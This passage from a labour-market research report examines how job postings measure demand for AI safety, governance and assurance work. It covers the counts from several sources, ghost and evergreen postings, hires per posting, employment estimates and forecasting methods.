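The 80,000 Hours board is curated, so a posting doesn't need to contain any particular phrase to be counted. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reports an average of 63 AI-related roles a month in 2023 and 105 in 2024, a rise of 67%. Most of the growth came during 2023. The number levelled off in 2024, then reached a record in January 2025.

The board listed 3,654 AI safety and security postings between 13 March 2023 and 9 March 2026. If these belong to the same category as the monthly averages, subtracting the postings for 2023 and 2024 leaves about 1,800 for the last 14 months, or roughly 125 a month. That is about a fifth more than the 2024 monthly average, so growth slowed sharply after the first jump.

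Some of the jump may have come from changes in how the board is curated. 80,000 Hours says it has become better at adding jobs over the years. Postings that need policy skills increased after mid-2023, around the time the organisation moved AI governance and policy to the top of its career rankings. The AI Security Institute also dates from that year, so there probably were more policy jobs, but the board's figures don't show how much of the increase came from new jobs and how much from the curators' greater interest in finding them.

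Each posting carries up to three tags for its main skills. Research appears on 43% of postings, policy on 24%, software engineering on 21%, operations and information security on 19% each, and management on 14%. Many jobs require a combination of skills. For example, 11% of postings carry both the research and policy tags.

The mix of tags depends heavily on the type of employer. Research is tagged on 86% of university postings and policy on 55% of postings from public institutions, while AI developers ask most often for information security. Of the 349 leadership postings, 52% are tagged with management and fewer than 9% with research. An overall average would therefore describe few employers, and it would be weighted towards the organisations that recruit most. Anthropic, one of 540 organisations, accounts for 253 postings, or 7%.

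Only 44 of the board's postings, or 1.2%, have a legal tag, but on Indeed, legal jobs have the highest share of responsible AI mentions. The board mainly lists jobs at organisations that work on severe risks from AI, while Indeed's data include ordinary firms that need a lawyer who understands AI. The specialist employers the board follows probably need few lawyers, but AI governance in general needs more than the board's figures suggest.

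### AI duties in privacy jobs

The study of US privacy postings by Yener and colleagues gives the clearest view of how the result changes with the threshold, because all the figures come from the same 1,143 advertisements:

| Evidence that the job involves AI | Share of privacy postings |
|---|---|
| Description mentions AI | 51% |
| Title includes "AI" | 6% |
| Posting falls in one of two themes centred on AI risk or AI law | 5.6% |
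| Employer asks for IAPP's AI governance certificate | 1.4% |

The highest figure is about 36 times the lowest. Even the strictest test, whether a posting asks for the AI certificate, doesn't directly measure AI governance work, because many people who do that work don't have the certificate. It is much newer than IAPP's main privacy qualification, which employers asked for in 373 postings, compared with 16 for the AI certificate.

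Between these extremes, employers seem to be adding AI to existing senior jobs. The title "Global Privacy Counsel" also appears as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance", and "VP, Product Privacy" as "VP, Product Privacy and AI Legal". When software grouped the postings by vocabulary, AI language also appeared in several themes, including data governance, legal work and risk monitoring.

The study covers a single summer, so it can't show how fast this is happening. Yener and colleagues point out that it also can't show whether a separate AI governance occupation is growing faster, because their search would have missed a posting for an "AI Governance Lead".

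### LinkedIn's 91%

The newest and least documented figure comes from LinkedIn, which said on 1 October 2026 that "AI safety roles have increased 91%" in the past year. In the announcement, which was for an AI recruiting tool, LinkedIn did not define an AI safety role or give the starting number of roles or the country covered. It used the figure, along with higher ones for other new jobs, to argue that recruiting has become harder.

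The word "roles" is also ambiguous. *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the 91% as growth in vacancies and says LinkedIn's chief executive, Daniel Shapero, presented the figure at the company's Talent Connect conference. Its examples of AI safety jobs include a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team, an Anthropic analyst who works partly on child safety, and a Google strategist for child and family safety policy. If LinkedIn's category covers a similar range of jobs, much of the increase could be in content policy and enforcement rather than in testing AI systems.

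It is also unclear whether safety is growing faster than other AI work. Two other LinkedIn figures lead to opposite answers:

- Postings that require AI literacy rose about 65% a year, according to Rijo (2026), in *LinkedIn members with AI literacy skills 78% more likely to be hired*. Compared with these, AI safety postings would have grown by an extra 16% (1.91 ÷ 1.65 ≈ 1.16).
- Postings for people who build AI rose 156% between 2024 and 2025, after 14% the year before, according to 雷科技's *靠AI逆天改命* (2026), a Chinese article on LinkedIn's research. Compared with these, AI safety would have lost about a quarter of its share (1.91 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.75).

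The periods don't match exactly, so neither calculation is reliable. LinkedIn's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. Growth of 14% followed by 156% would nearly triple the number of AI postings in two years, but in August 2026 LinkedIn said US AI postings had "roughly doubled since 2023". The higher figure may include other countries, or the two may use different definitions.

The 91% growth figure is reasonable evidence that jobs LinkedIn classes as AI safety are growing quickly. It shouldn't be the starting point for a forecast, and it can't be combined with a count from another source. For example, applying 91% growth to the 107,000 postings in the largest study would produce a total for a category that neither source measured.

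### What holds across definitions

The table compares the six counts. It leaves out Rathinam and Kinoshita's classifier because the classifier identifies jobs in developing AI rather than checking it.

| Source | Place and period | What qualifies a posting | Level | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues | US, 2018–2023 | AI keyword plus an ethics or governance keyword | 14% of AI postings, about 107,000 a year | Each set from about 6% to 10% of AI postings |
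| Bittle | US, first half of 2023 | "AI" combined with "ethical", "responsible" or similar | 0.47% of AI postings, about 530 | Share four times that of 2019 |
| Indeed Hiring Lab | 22 countries, year to March 2025 | Phrase such as "responsible AI" or "AI governance" | 0.9% of AI postings | From almost zero in 2019 |
| 80,000 Hours board | Several countries, March 2023 to March 2026 | Curators' judgement | 3,654, about 100 a month | Monthly average up 67% from 2023 to 2024 |
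| Yener and colleagues | US, summer 2025 | Privacy job that mentions AI | 51% of 1,143 privacy postings | Not measured |
| LinkedIn | Country not given, year to autumn 2026 | Not given | Not given | Up 91% |

All five sources that measure change found an increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the possible errors would also push the counts up. Employers have adopted new vocabulary, databases have added sources and curators have found more of the jobs that exist. Indeed's data, for instance, probably start near zero partly because few people said "responsible AI" in 2019. But the sources don't all share the same errors. The 80,000 Hours curators don't depend on a phrase, and Wiese and colleagues used a fixed list of mostly older words such as "compliance" and "privacy". Since these sources all show growth despite their differences, the amount of work has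 probably grown.

The work is also a small part of the labour market on every count that allows the calculation. Measured against the roughly 39 million US postings in 2023, the largest count is about one posting in 370 and Bittle's is about one in 37,000. Indeed's US figure, 1% of AI postings, falls between them. If AI postings make up 1.6% (Lightcast, 2024) to 4.2% (Indeed, December 2025) of all postings, about one posting in 2,400 to 6,200 mentions responsible AI. Whether the work is a small part of AI hiring depends on the definition, since one gives a share of 14%, which is not negligible.

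The counts that cover ordinary employers also all show that much of the work is in existing occupations. Wiese and colleagues found it among data scientists and financial specialists, Indeed among lawyers and bankers, and Yener and colleagues among privacy staff. The 80,000 Hours board mostly lists specialist jobs, so it can't be used to check this. This is probably the most useful published result for training programmes. A short course in AI governance for bank risk managers may prepare people for more of the advertised work than a new degree for AI ethicists would.

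The number of postings and their growth rate depend almost entirely on the definition used. The two Lightcast counts differ by a factor of 100. Annual growth is about 11% for each of the sets that Wiese and colleagues counted, about 40% for the share Bittle measured, 67% on the 80,000 Hours board in its fastest year and 91% on LinkedIn. Averaging these rates would be meaningless because they cover different years, and some are for a share while others are for a number. If growth stayed constant, postings would double in under seven years at 11% and in about 13 months at 91%.

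The best single figure to use depends on the purpose. The Wiese total is the best available guide to how many AI jobs ask for some knowledge of ethics, privacy or compliance. Indeed's share is better for how often employers name responsible AI, and the 80,000 Hours board is better for specialist safety jobs. None of them gives the number of people whose main job is to check AI systems.

### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

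None of the six counts gives separate totals for red teaming, evaluation and audit. The published phrases are also more likely to match some of these jobs than others. The title of RSI Security's "AI Governance Lead Auditor" job contains Indeed's phrase "AI governance". OpenAI's "Red Team Specialist" and METR's "Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution" match one of the published examples only if it appears in the job description.

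The nearest available figure for red teaming is the 683 postings on the 80,000 Hours board with an information-security tag. This count is far too broad, because the tag also covers people who protect a company's networks or stop others from stealing its models. It can also miss red-teaming jobs, since a posting for a biologist to red-team a model for biological risks might have only a research tag.

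The evidence on evaluation is slightly better because some employers specialise in it. The AI Security Institute has 215 postings on the board, or about six a month. Just over half are tagged as research, 39% as policy and a third as software engineering. Although the institute is built around testing, a substantial part of its recruitment is for other work, so counting all its postings as evaluation jobs would overstate their number.

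Demand for audit work is the hardest to measure from these sources. In the privacy study, 107 of the 1,143 postings mention privacy impact assessments, which resemble audits but concern personal data and need not involve AI. LinkedIn reports that "AI forensic analyst" roles rose 169% in a year but gives no starting number. InternetUA describes these as jobs in the forensic analysis of AI systems, so they may include investigations after something has gone wrong.

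Filling this gap for specialist jobs would take fairly little work. At two minutes per posting, one person could read all 3,654 descriptions from the 80,000 Hours board in about 120 hours and record whether each job involves attacking systems, measuring them, auditing them or something else.

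## From postings to hires and headcount

One job advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and employers fill some jobs without advertising them. Researchers therefore have to convert even a perfect count of assurance postings to estimate how many people employers hired or how many now do the work.

### What one advertisement can stand for

A ghost posting advertises a job that the employer doesn't currently intend to fill. In letters to federal agencies, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote that employers may want a list of candidates for later, or want investors to think the company is growing. Cheap advertising makes this easier. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (Ng, 2024) cites a manufacturer who needed only one hire but paid a recruitment site $400 a month for three listings, with no extra charge for the other two.

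An advertisement that leads to no hire may still have been genuine, because the employer may have frozen hiring after placing it or given the job to someone already on the staff. A recruitment specialist quoted by SHRM, a professional association for human-resources staff, suspects that many supposed ghost listings are old ones that nobody deleted.

Employers keep an evergreen posting open indefinitely to collect applicants for repeated or possible hires. OpenAI seems to do this for safety research. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a service that archives company job boards, listed 749 open roles at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The oldest, "Researcher, Robustness & Safety Training", had been open for 3.2 years, and "Researcher, Alignment" for 2.0 years. Evergreen recruiting is a likelier explanation for most of the ten oldest listings than FirstIn's suggestion that such roles have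 a high bar, the wrong pay or no takers. The ten include a data engineer job that had been open for 2.9 years, and OpenAI has presumably hired a data engineer in that time.

These postings can make counts understate or overstate hiring. A count of new postings would include the robustness job only once, in 2023, no matter how many people OpenAI has hired through it since, while a monthly count of live postings would include it even in months when the company hired nobody.

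Expressions of interest are even harder to convert into a number of vacancies. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's job board had eight entries, of which four were for specific jobs and four invited expressions of interest. One of those invitations was for a research director, which is presumably a single job, and another was for "Technical Roles". The eight entries could therefore have represented only four vacancies, if the invitations didn't correspond to current openings, or more than eight, if the institute wanted several people for the technical roles.

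Advertisements for technical jobs often cover several openings. *Application Flows* (Davis and Samaniego de la Parra, 2024) examines 7.5 million postings from 2012 to 2017 on Dice.com, a US job board for technical occupations. For about three quarters of them, most applications arrived within two weeks and the employer removed the advertisement within 30 days. Most of the postings that stayed up for many weeks or months covered more than one opening. Recruitment and staffing firms placed 67% of all postings, and recruitment firms were especially likely to use one advertisement for several vacancies, cities or employers.

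### How long postings stay open

As with vacancies, the number of live postings equals the number of new postings each month multiplied by the average number of months each stays open. Suppose employers place 100 new postings a month and make one hire from each. If postings stay open for 1.5 months, 150 are live at a time, and if they stay open for 3 months, 300 are live, but employers hire 100 people a month in both cases.

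Counts of new and active postings often move differently. LinkUp's *October 2025 Jobs Recap* (2025) reports that new US postings rose 4.1% in a month while active postings rose only 0.1%, to 4.16 million. Employers must have been taking postings down almost as fast as they added them.

Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) found that the time from posting to hire has risen as the US labour market has weakened. Axios' *Applying for jobs is easier than ever. Getting one isn't* (2026) gives Indeed's estimate that jobs take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic. If employers leave advertisements up until they fill the job, this alone would raise the number of live postings by nearly 25%. A rise in applications may explain part of the delay. BambooHR's *More Applicants, Fewer Hires*, based on the company's human-resources software, reports that applicants per posting rose from about 46 in 2021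 to 95 in 2025.

Many employers take the advertisement down long before they fill the job. On Dice.com, standard postings stayed up for 9.4 days on average, while Davis and Samaniego de la Parra estimate that comparable vacancies lasted 40.2 days. Employers spent most of those 40 days interviewing, choosing and negotiating. If employers open 100 jobs a month, these durations imply about 31 live advertisements and 134 unfilled jobs at any given time.

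Dice.com's customers pay for a fixed number of slots, so an old advertisement takes up space that they could use for a new one. An employer pays nothing to leave an advertisement on its own website, so Dice.com's average time open would be far too short for OpenAI's careers page. The average time open should come from the same source as the postings.

### How common ghost postings are

The best recent estimate of ghost postings comes from Greenhouse, whose software employers use to manage applications. Greenhouse counted a posting as a ghost if it received at least one application but led to no hiring activity, such as an interview or a test. *Nearly 1 In 5 Job Ads May Be Fake “Ghost Jobs”* (Allwork.Space, 2026) reports that Greenhouse classed about 19% of postings as ghosts in the second quarter of 2026. The figure was 17% a year earlier, according to the ABA Journal, and is usually between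 18% and 22%, according to Axios. *‘Ghost jobs’ are rising in this bellwether for the white-collar economy* (Boyle, 2024) reports a higher rate in consulting, at 31% in the second quarter of 2024. This matters for assurance because consultancies sell AI audits.

Greenhouse's method has the advantage of using records of what employers did with applications. But it can't distinguish an employer that never meant to hire from one that had its budget cut. It could also count an honest expression of interest as a ghost job if people applied and the employer interviewed none of them. This could happen to the AI Security Institute's expressions of interest, because its job board runs on Greenhouse's software.

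Ng reached a similar figure, 21%, using 269,347 English-language reviews of job interviews from Glassdoor, a website where people rate employers. ChatGPT labelled 2,000 of the reviews according to whether they suggested a ghost job, and Ng used those labels to train a smaller model to classify the rest. A keyword search flagged only 1.6%. Ng prefers the higher figure partly because it is closer to an expert's statement that half of postings lead to no hire. This is weak support, since postings can end without a hire for many reasons.

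The 19% and 21% figures are probably close by coincidence. Greenhouse counts postings that led to no interviews, while nearly everyone who writes an interview review was interviewed, so the two methods barely overlap. Ng's figure is also a share of reviews, not postings, and his model flagged about three quarters of the reviews that described a negative experience, so it may mostly detect slow or rude recruiters. He still finds more signs of ghost jobs in skilled work, which would be a concern for assurance if the model is right.

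Other widely quoted figures are much less reliable. Built In's *Ghost Jobs* cites a survey in which nearly 40% of more than 1,600 hiring managers said they had posted a fake listing in 2024. This is a share of managers, and the share of listings that are fake could be much smaller. If 100 managers each posted 20 listings, and 40 of those managers included one fake, only 2% of the listings would be fake.

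Some companies estimate ghost jobs by counting old listings. Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* sampled 176,268 Indeed listings and flagged every one that had been up for at least 30 days as a potential ghost job. Entrepreneur, a business magazine, reports an analysis with a similar rule that put the share of potential ghost jobs at 30.5% in Los Angeles and 16.6% in Seattle. On Dice.com, however, a long-running advertisement was usually for several jobs.

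Counting the listings live on one day also overstates the share of advertisements that stay up for a long time. Suppose employers place 100 advertisements a month, and 90 stay up for ten days and 10 for three months. On any given day, 30 of each kind are live, and 20 of these 60 are more than a month old. The rule would flag a third of live listings, although only a tenth of advertisements last that long.

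A third method subtracts monthly hires from job openings in the official US survey. *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired* (Shibu, 2025) reports a company's conclusion from this survey that nearly one in three openings was a ghost, or 2.2 million in a single month. Gallego also treats the gap as a sign of ghost jobs. But the survey counts openings at one point in time and hires over a whole month, so the gap depends on how long jobs take to fill. In the earlier example with 150 live jobs and 100 hires a month, the subtraction gives 50 ghosts, or one in three, even though employers fill every job. If jobs take three months to fill, it gives two in three.

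New laws could soon change job-posting data. According to Allwork.Space, New York has passed legislation that would require employers to state when they expect to fill a job and remove the advertisement afterwards, with fines for violations. Enforcement would probably reduce the number of live postings in the state without changing hiring.

### Hires per posting

A researcher can avoid the question of intent by counting how many hires follow each posting. Revelio Labs' *Ghost Jobs* (2023) did this for the United States by matching postings to new jobs in people's online professional profiles. The two had to agree on company, role, seniority and state, and the job had to start within six months. Hires per posting fell from 0.75 in 2018 to below 0.5 in 2023, and Built In reports a later Revelio Labs figure of below 0.4 for 2024. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) shows that postings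 per external hire have risen for six years, so the change began before ChatGPT's release.

At these rates, 1,000 postings would lead to about 400 to 750 hires. A researcher who uses such a ratio shouldn't also subtract 19% for ghost postings, because the ratio already includes postings that led to no hire.

The ratio could easily be wrong for assurance jobs. If METR advertises for a "Member of Technical Staff" and the engineer it hires has a profile that says "AI safety researcher", the posting may not be matched to the hire. Reposting also lowers the ratio, because one hard-to-fill job appears several times. An evergreen advertisement can raise it by leading to many hires. Revelio Labs lists labour shortages, economic uncertainty and employers that keep listings open without meaning to hire as possible causes of the fall.

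Data from BambooHR, an HR software company, also suggest that a posting now leads to fewer hires than it did a few years ago. Completed hires in its data fell from 1.34 million in 2022 to 1.05 million in 2025, while postings stayed at roughly 16,000 a month. That is more than five hires per posting in 2025, about ten times Revelio's ratio, probably because many BambooHR customers use it to manage their staff but advertise jobs elsewhere.

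### Why a job stays open

A job may stay open because few people can do it, because the employer rejects most applicants or because the employer isn't trying very hard to fill it. The age of the advertisement doesn't reveal which. Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger (2013), in *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring*, used individual employers' answers to the official US survey to study this. They started with the vacancy yield:

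vacancy yield = hires during a month ÷ vacancies at the end of the previous month

The average yield from 2001 to 2006 was 1.3. It was 3.1 in construction, but only 0.8 in government and in the information sector, which includes software publishers. The yield can exceed 1 because employers open and fill some jobs within the same month, before the survey can record a vacancy.

To correct for this, Davis and colleagues modelled hiring day by day. In their model, employers each day fill a fixed share of the jobs open the day before, withdraw a few and add new ones. The researchers then found the daily fill rate and the flow of new vacancies that reproduced the monthly figures. Employers filled about 5% of vacancies per working day, so the average vacancy lasted 20 working days. The average was 32 working days in the information sector, 39 at workplaces with at least 5,000 employees and about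 17 at those with fewer than ten.

When hiring is steady, there is a simpler approximation:

daily fill rate ≈ vacancy yield ÷ 26 working days

If a group of AI evaluators has ten vacancies at the end of March and hires three people in April, its yield is 0.3 and its fill rate is about 1.2% a day. Its vacancies last about 87 working days, nearly three times the average for the information sector.

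The most useful result for interpreting slow recruitment is that fast-growing workplaces fill vacancies more quickly. Workplaces with stable employment filled 1% to 2% of their vacancies a day, while those that grew by at least 7% in a month filled more than 10%. The pattern was even stronger when comparing the same workplace at different times, so it doesn't just reflect differences between types of employer. The researchers concluded that employers who want to grow recruit more intensively, for example by advertising more, offering better pay, screening faster or accepting a wider range of candidates.

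Comparing how long employers take to fill similar jobs is one way to test for a shortage. If one AI developer takes six months to hire a red teamer while its competitors take six weeks, a general shortage of red teamers is a poor explanation for the delay. A shortage is much more likely if they all take six months despite raising pay and advertising widely.

High standards and low intent both slow down hiring, so telling them apart takes recruitment records as well as the fill rate. An employer with high standards interviews many people and makes few offers, while one with little intention of hiring interviews hardly anyone. In a real shortage, the employer gets few suitable applicants or has its offers turned down. Low pay can also slow hiring, but it is unlikely to be why OpenAI's alignment advertisement has been up for two years, since the company offers up to $445,000 for misalignment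 research.

Counting an evergreen advertisement as a single vacancy makes the yield meaningless. An advertisement that leads to five hires a month would have a yield of 5, even if the employer had 20 jobs to fill.

### Hires without an advertisement

Many people get jobs without answering an advertisement. Davis and colleagues found that 42% of hires were at workplaces that had reported no vacancy at the end of the previous month. That figure overstates hiring without a vacancy, because some of those jobs opened and were filled within the month. An earlier version of the paper, *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (2009), estimated that more than one in six hires happened without a vacancy. The share of hires without a public advertisement should be higher, because the official survey counts a job as vacant even if the employer recruits only by word of mouth.

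Nobody seems to have measured this for AI assurance, but several routes are easy to miss:

- An evaluation group hires a former colleague on a staff member's recommendation.
- A funder or employer invites a few researchers to apply in a closed round.
- An AI developer moves one of its software engineers to its red team.
- A contractor becomes a permanent employee.
- A research fellow gets a job offer when the fellowship ends, so at most the fellowship was advertised.
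- A bank buys an AI audit from a consultancy, which assigns it to existing staff.

When an engineer moves into assurance from another team at the same company, assurance headcount rises by one, but the move appears in neither job postings nor official hiring figures. An audit contract can increase the amount of assurance work without anyone changing jobs.

Unadvertised hiring also distorts comparisons between employers. Governments usually have to run a formal search, as Davis and colleagues point out, so nearly all of their outside hires should follow a vacancy. Private companies have more freedom to hire without one. The AI Security Institute's 215 postings on the 80,000 Hours board therefore probably reflect more of its hiring than the same number would for an AI developer, and the public sector's share of postings probably overstates its share of hires.

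### CSET's estimate of employment

Researchers can also use postings to estimate how many people already do a type of work. Rathinam and Kinoshita did this for AI development, using the postings that their classifier had identified. They made a separate calculation for each occupation:

AI workers in an occupation = (AI postings ÷ all postings in the occupation) × people employed in it

The classifier flagged 52% of data scientist postings, so if there were 200,000 data scientists, the method would count 104,000 of them as AI development workers. Adding up all occupations gave about 519,000 AI development workers in the United States as of March 2026, or 0.3% of the workforce. CSET's older definition, which includes every worker in the chosen occupations, gave nearly 28 million.

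The method assumes that AI jobs make up the same share of an occupation's postings as of its existing jobs. Rathinam and Kinoshita cite research on other skills in support, but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption is reasonable for a mature specialty but likely to fail for a new one, because employers in a growing specialty have to fill new jobs as well as replace people who leave.

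Suppose an occupation employs 10,000 people, 500 of whom evaluate AI systems. Every year, 15% of each group leaves and has to be replaced. The evaluators also grow by 50% a year, while the rest of the occupation doesn't grow. If employers advertise each job once, the postings are:

| | People employed | Postings for replacements | Postings for growth | All postings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluators | 500 | 75 | 250 | 325 |
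| Everyone else | 9,500 | 1,425 | 0 | 1,425 |

Evaluators are 5% of the workers but 18.6% of the postings, so the method would estimate 1,860 evaluators, nearly four times the true number. If their jobs were also harder to fill and employers advertised each one twice, the estimate would be about 3,130.

A researcher who knows the rates of growth and turnover can correct this:

people employed = jobs filled per year ÷ (growth rate + turnover rate)

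In the example, 325 ÷ 0.65 gives 500. The growth rate is often what the researcher is trying to find, so it has to come from a source other than the postings.

The estimate also depends on which years' posting shares Rathinam and Kinoshita applied to current employment, but they don't state the years. AI development's share was much higher in 2025 than its average since 2010. Using older shares would happen to reduce the overestimate caused by recent growth.

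Postings can also undercount some workers. Managers, such as vice presidents of engineering, make up a larger share of CSET's estimated workforce than of the postings it studied, possibly because companies promote people into these jobs instead of advertising them. Postings also miss assurance workers, because firms give much of the work to lawyers and privacy staff they already employ. Estimates based on posting shares could therefore overstate the number of specialist evaluators and understate the number of people in embedded roles.

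False positives also inflate the employment estimate. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of postings in every occupation, the estimate for a workforce of 160 million will be 160,000 assurance workers too high.

### Checking the estimates against staff records

Staff records provide a check on figures based on postings, and each type has different gaps:

| Source | What it can add | Main weakness for assurance work |
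|---|---|---|
| Online staff profiles | Referrals, internal transfers and departures | People choose their own titles and may not update them |
| Payroll records | Accurate dates and numbers of paid staff | Contractors are usually missing, and job titles can be vague |
| Published headcounts | A total for a known organisation | Few employers report assurance staff separately |

Revelio Labs' *RPLS Methodology* describes how the company uses online profiles to estimate US employment, hiring and departures, as a complement to official statistics. Profiles are probably the best way to find specialists who never answered an advertisement. But the AI headcount series in the company's tracker includes everyone from AI engineers to workers who build data centres, so it is much too broad to count AI safety and assurance workers. Profiles are also only a partial check on CSET's figure, because CSET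 took its workforce data from Lightcast's collection of profiles.

Payroll records would give a more reliable headcount for any employer willing to share them, but someone would still have to decide which employees do assurance work. An evaluator may be listed as "Member of Technical Staff", which is no clearer on a payroll than in an advertisement, and a payroll entry for a company lawyer doesn't show how much time the lawyer spends on AI.

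Published headcounts are most useful for organisations that do little except assurance. If an evaluation group grows from 100 to 130 people in a year while 15 leave, it must have hired 45. If it placed 60 postings for specific jobs that year, it made 0.75 hires per posting, including any through referrals. Repeating this for a dozen such groups would give a conversion rate based on assurance employers, which would be far better than one borrowed from the whole labour market. That rate would probably be too low for banks and law firms, where existing employees can take on the work without the firm advertising a job.

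## Forecasting demand

Forecasters can extend the trend in past postings, fit a curve to them that levels off, use an official projection for a similar occupation, or calculate how much labour a new law will require. The first two methods predict the number of postings, while official projections predict employment. Calculations based on a law predict an amount of work, much of which existing staff may do.

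### Extending a trend

The simplest forecast needs only a current count and a growth rate:

future postings = current postings × (1 + annual growth rate)^years

At the 91% growth that LinkedIn announced for AI safety roles, 1,000 postings would become about 25,400 in five years (1.91^5 ≈ 25.4). Halving the growth rate would cut the forecast by about three quarters, to about 6,500.

High growth rates are common when a count starts low, because one new team can double it. They are also hard to measure. Suppose a researcher finds 20 red-teaming postings in one year and 38 in the next, a 90% increase. Even if every posting is classified correctly, chance variation in how many jobs employers advertise gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 226% for the underlying growth rate. If growth continued at the same rate for five years, postings would multiply by 1.7 at the low end of that interval and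 by about 370 at the high end.

With 2,000 postings followed by 3,800, the measured growth is still 90%, but the interval narrows to about 80% to 101%. Sustained for five years, growth in that range would multiply postings by 19 to 32. These intervals assume that postings are independent, but employers often advertise several jobs at once, so the true intervals are wider. A large sample also doesn't reduce the bigger uncertainty, which is whether last year's growth will continue.

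### A backtest from the 2022 peak

A backtest applies a forecasting method to old data and compares the forecast with what happened next. The 2023 fall in AI postings allows a simple backtest for AI jobs in general, but not for assurance jobs.

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the number of US postings that mention AI almost tripled between February 2020 and March 2022. That is growth of nearly 70% a year. A forecaster who extended that rate to the end of 2025 would have predicted about 20 times the February 2020 level. The actual figure was 2.3 times, below the 2022 peak. Predicting no change from March 2022 would have been too high by only about a quarter.

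The table adds two more tests. One extends the growth that Wiese and colleagues found between 2018 and 2022. The other starts from the fall in AI's share of US postings from 2.0% in 2022 to 1.6% in 2023, which Hatton reported in the Lightcast article *What Happens When AI Job Postings Go Down?*

| Series and horizon | Trend forecast | No-change forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiese and colleagues' AI postings, one year (2022 to 2023) | 2.4 times the 2018 level | Nearly 2 times | Just above the 2018 level |
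| Lightcast's AI share, two years (2023 to 2025) | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| Indeed's AI postings, almost four years (March 2022 to December 2025) | About 20 times the February 2020 level | Almost 3 times | 2.3 times |

The no-change forecast was closer in all three tests but still badly wrong in two of them. The tests all cover the same boom, slump and recovery, so they can't establish a normal error rate for forecasts from postings. They show that an error of a factor of two is possible within a year.

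Hatton suggests that the 2023 fall occurred because many of the top recruiters of AI staff, including Amazon, Deloitte and Capital One, cut back their postings. Amazon also advertised relatively more jobs for drivers and packers and fewer for software developers. A count of assurance postings can depend on even fewer employers. The AI Security Institute placed more than half of the public-sector postings on the 80,000 Hours board, so a hiring freeze at the institute could turn that sector's growth into a decline.

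Revisions to old data can also change whether a forecast was right. Lightcast originally put AI's share of job postings in 2022 at 2.0%, but the growth rates it published in 2026 imply about 1.45%. The share in 2024 was about 1.6%, so a 2022 forecast that it would rise by 2024 would be right according to the revised data but wrong according to the figure available when the forecast was made.

### Adoption curves

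Rapid growth has to slow eventually, so some forecasters use an S-shaped adoption curve, in which postings grow quickly at first and then level off near a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve:

postings after t years = ceiling ÷ [1 + (ceiling ÷ current postings − 1) ÷ g^t]

Here g is the yearly growth factor when postings are still far below the ceiling, or 1.91 for growth of 91%. Starting from 1,000 postings, the choice of ceiling hardly matters at first but later determines most of the forecast:

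| | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling of 10,000 | 1,750 | 7,400 |
| Ceiling of 100,000 | 1,890 | 20,400 |
| No ceiling | 1,910 | 25,400 |

After a year, the two ceilings give counts that differ by about 8%, which is less than the error in most counts of assurance postings. A forecaster therefore can't infer the ceiling from early data and has to get it from another source, such as the number of organisations that a law covers.

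A logistic curve never falls, so a single one also can't describe the slump in AI postings between early 2022 and mid-2023. Indeed Hiring Lab attributes the growth before the slump to older techniques such as machine learning, and the recovery after it to generative AI. Demand for assurance work could come in waves too, one driven by AI developers' own testing and another by legal duties, so it would be better to forecast them separately.

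### Official occupational projections

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics forecasts employment in each industry and estimates each occupation's share of those jobs. If an industry is forecast to employ 2 million people, 1% of them security analysts, that industry adds 20,000 jobs to the national forecast for security analysts.

No official projection covers AI assurance, because it has no occupation code. Information security analysts are a possible comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* projects that their number will grow 21%, from 192,900 in 2025 to 233,400 in 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. That is about 1.9% a year, a rate at which 1,000 AI assurance jobs would become about 1,100 in five years. At 91% a year, they would become 646,000 in ten years, more than three times the number of information security analysts in 2025.

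LinkedIn and the bureau could both be right, since LinkedIn describes one year of recruitment in a new field and the bureau describes ten years of employment in an established one. But the comparison is a good reason to doubt any long-term forecast that starts from LinkedIn's rate. A specialty can grow much faster than its occupation for a few years, but not for decades unless it takes over most of the occupation's jobs.

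Employment growth also understates how many people employers will have to recruit. The bureau expects about 14,100 openings a year for information security analysts, or 141,000 over the decade, but expects employment to rise by only 40,600. Most of the other openings will come from people who change occupation or leave the labour force. A training programme that planned only for the new jobs would miss about 70% of the openings.

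The headline growth rate has fallen in each recent edition. It was 33% for 2023 to 2033, according to MyFuture's *Information Security Analysts*, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics then gave 29% for 2024 to 2034 before the current 21%. The predicted number of jobs barely changed in the latest edition. O\*NET OnLine's *Texas Employment Trends* gives the previous forecast as a rise from 182,800 to 234,900, and the new end point is only 1,500 lower, although it is a year later. The rate fell mainly because the starting figure had already risen by about 10,000.

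The comparison may still be misleading for AI assurance. Information security analysts mostly protect networks, and a new duty to audit AI could double the number of AI auditors without noticeably changing the number of information security analysts. A forecast of that duty's effect would do better to start from what the duty requires.

### Laws and commitments that create assurance work

Some legal duties require an independent auditor, while a company's own staff can meet others. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

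| Law or commitment | Date | Who can do the work |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Staff |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Companies to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 | Outside auditor, plus an internal team |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Staff |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Outside auditor for the annual audit, staff for the rest |
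| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 | Mostly staff |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 | Depends on the product; often an outside body |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems for public authorities that are already on the market when the duties start | 2 August 2030, as in the original Act | Depends on the system |

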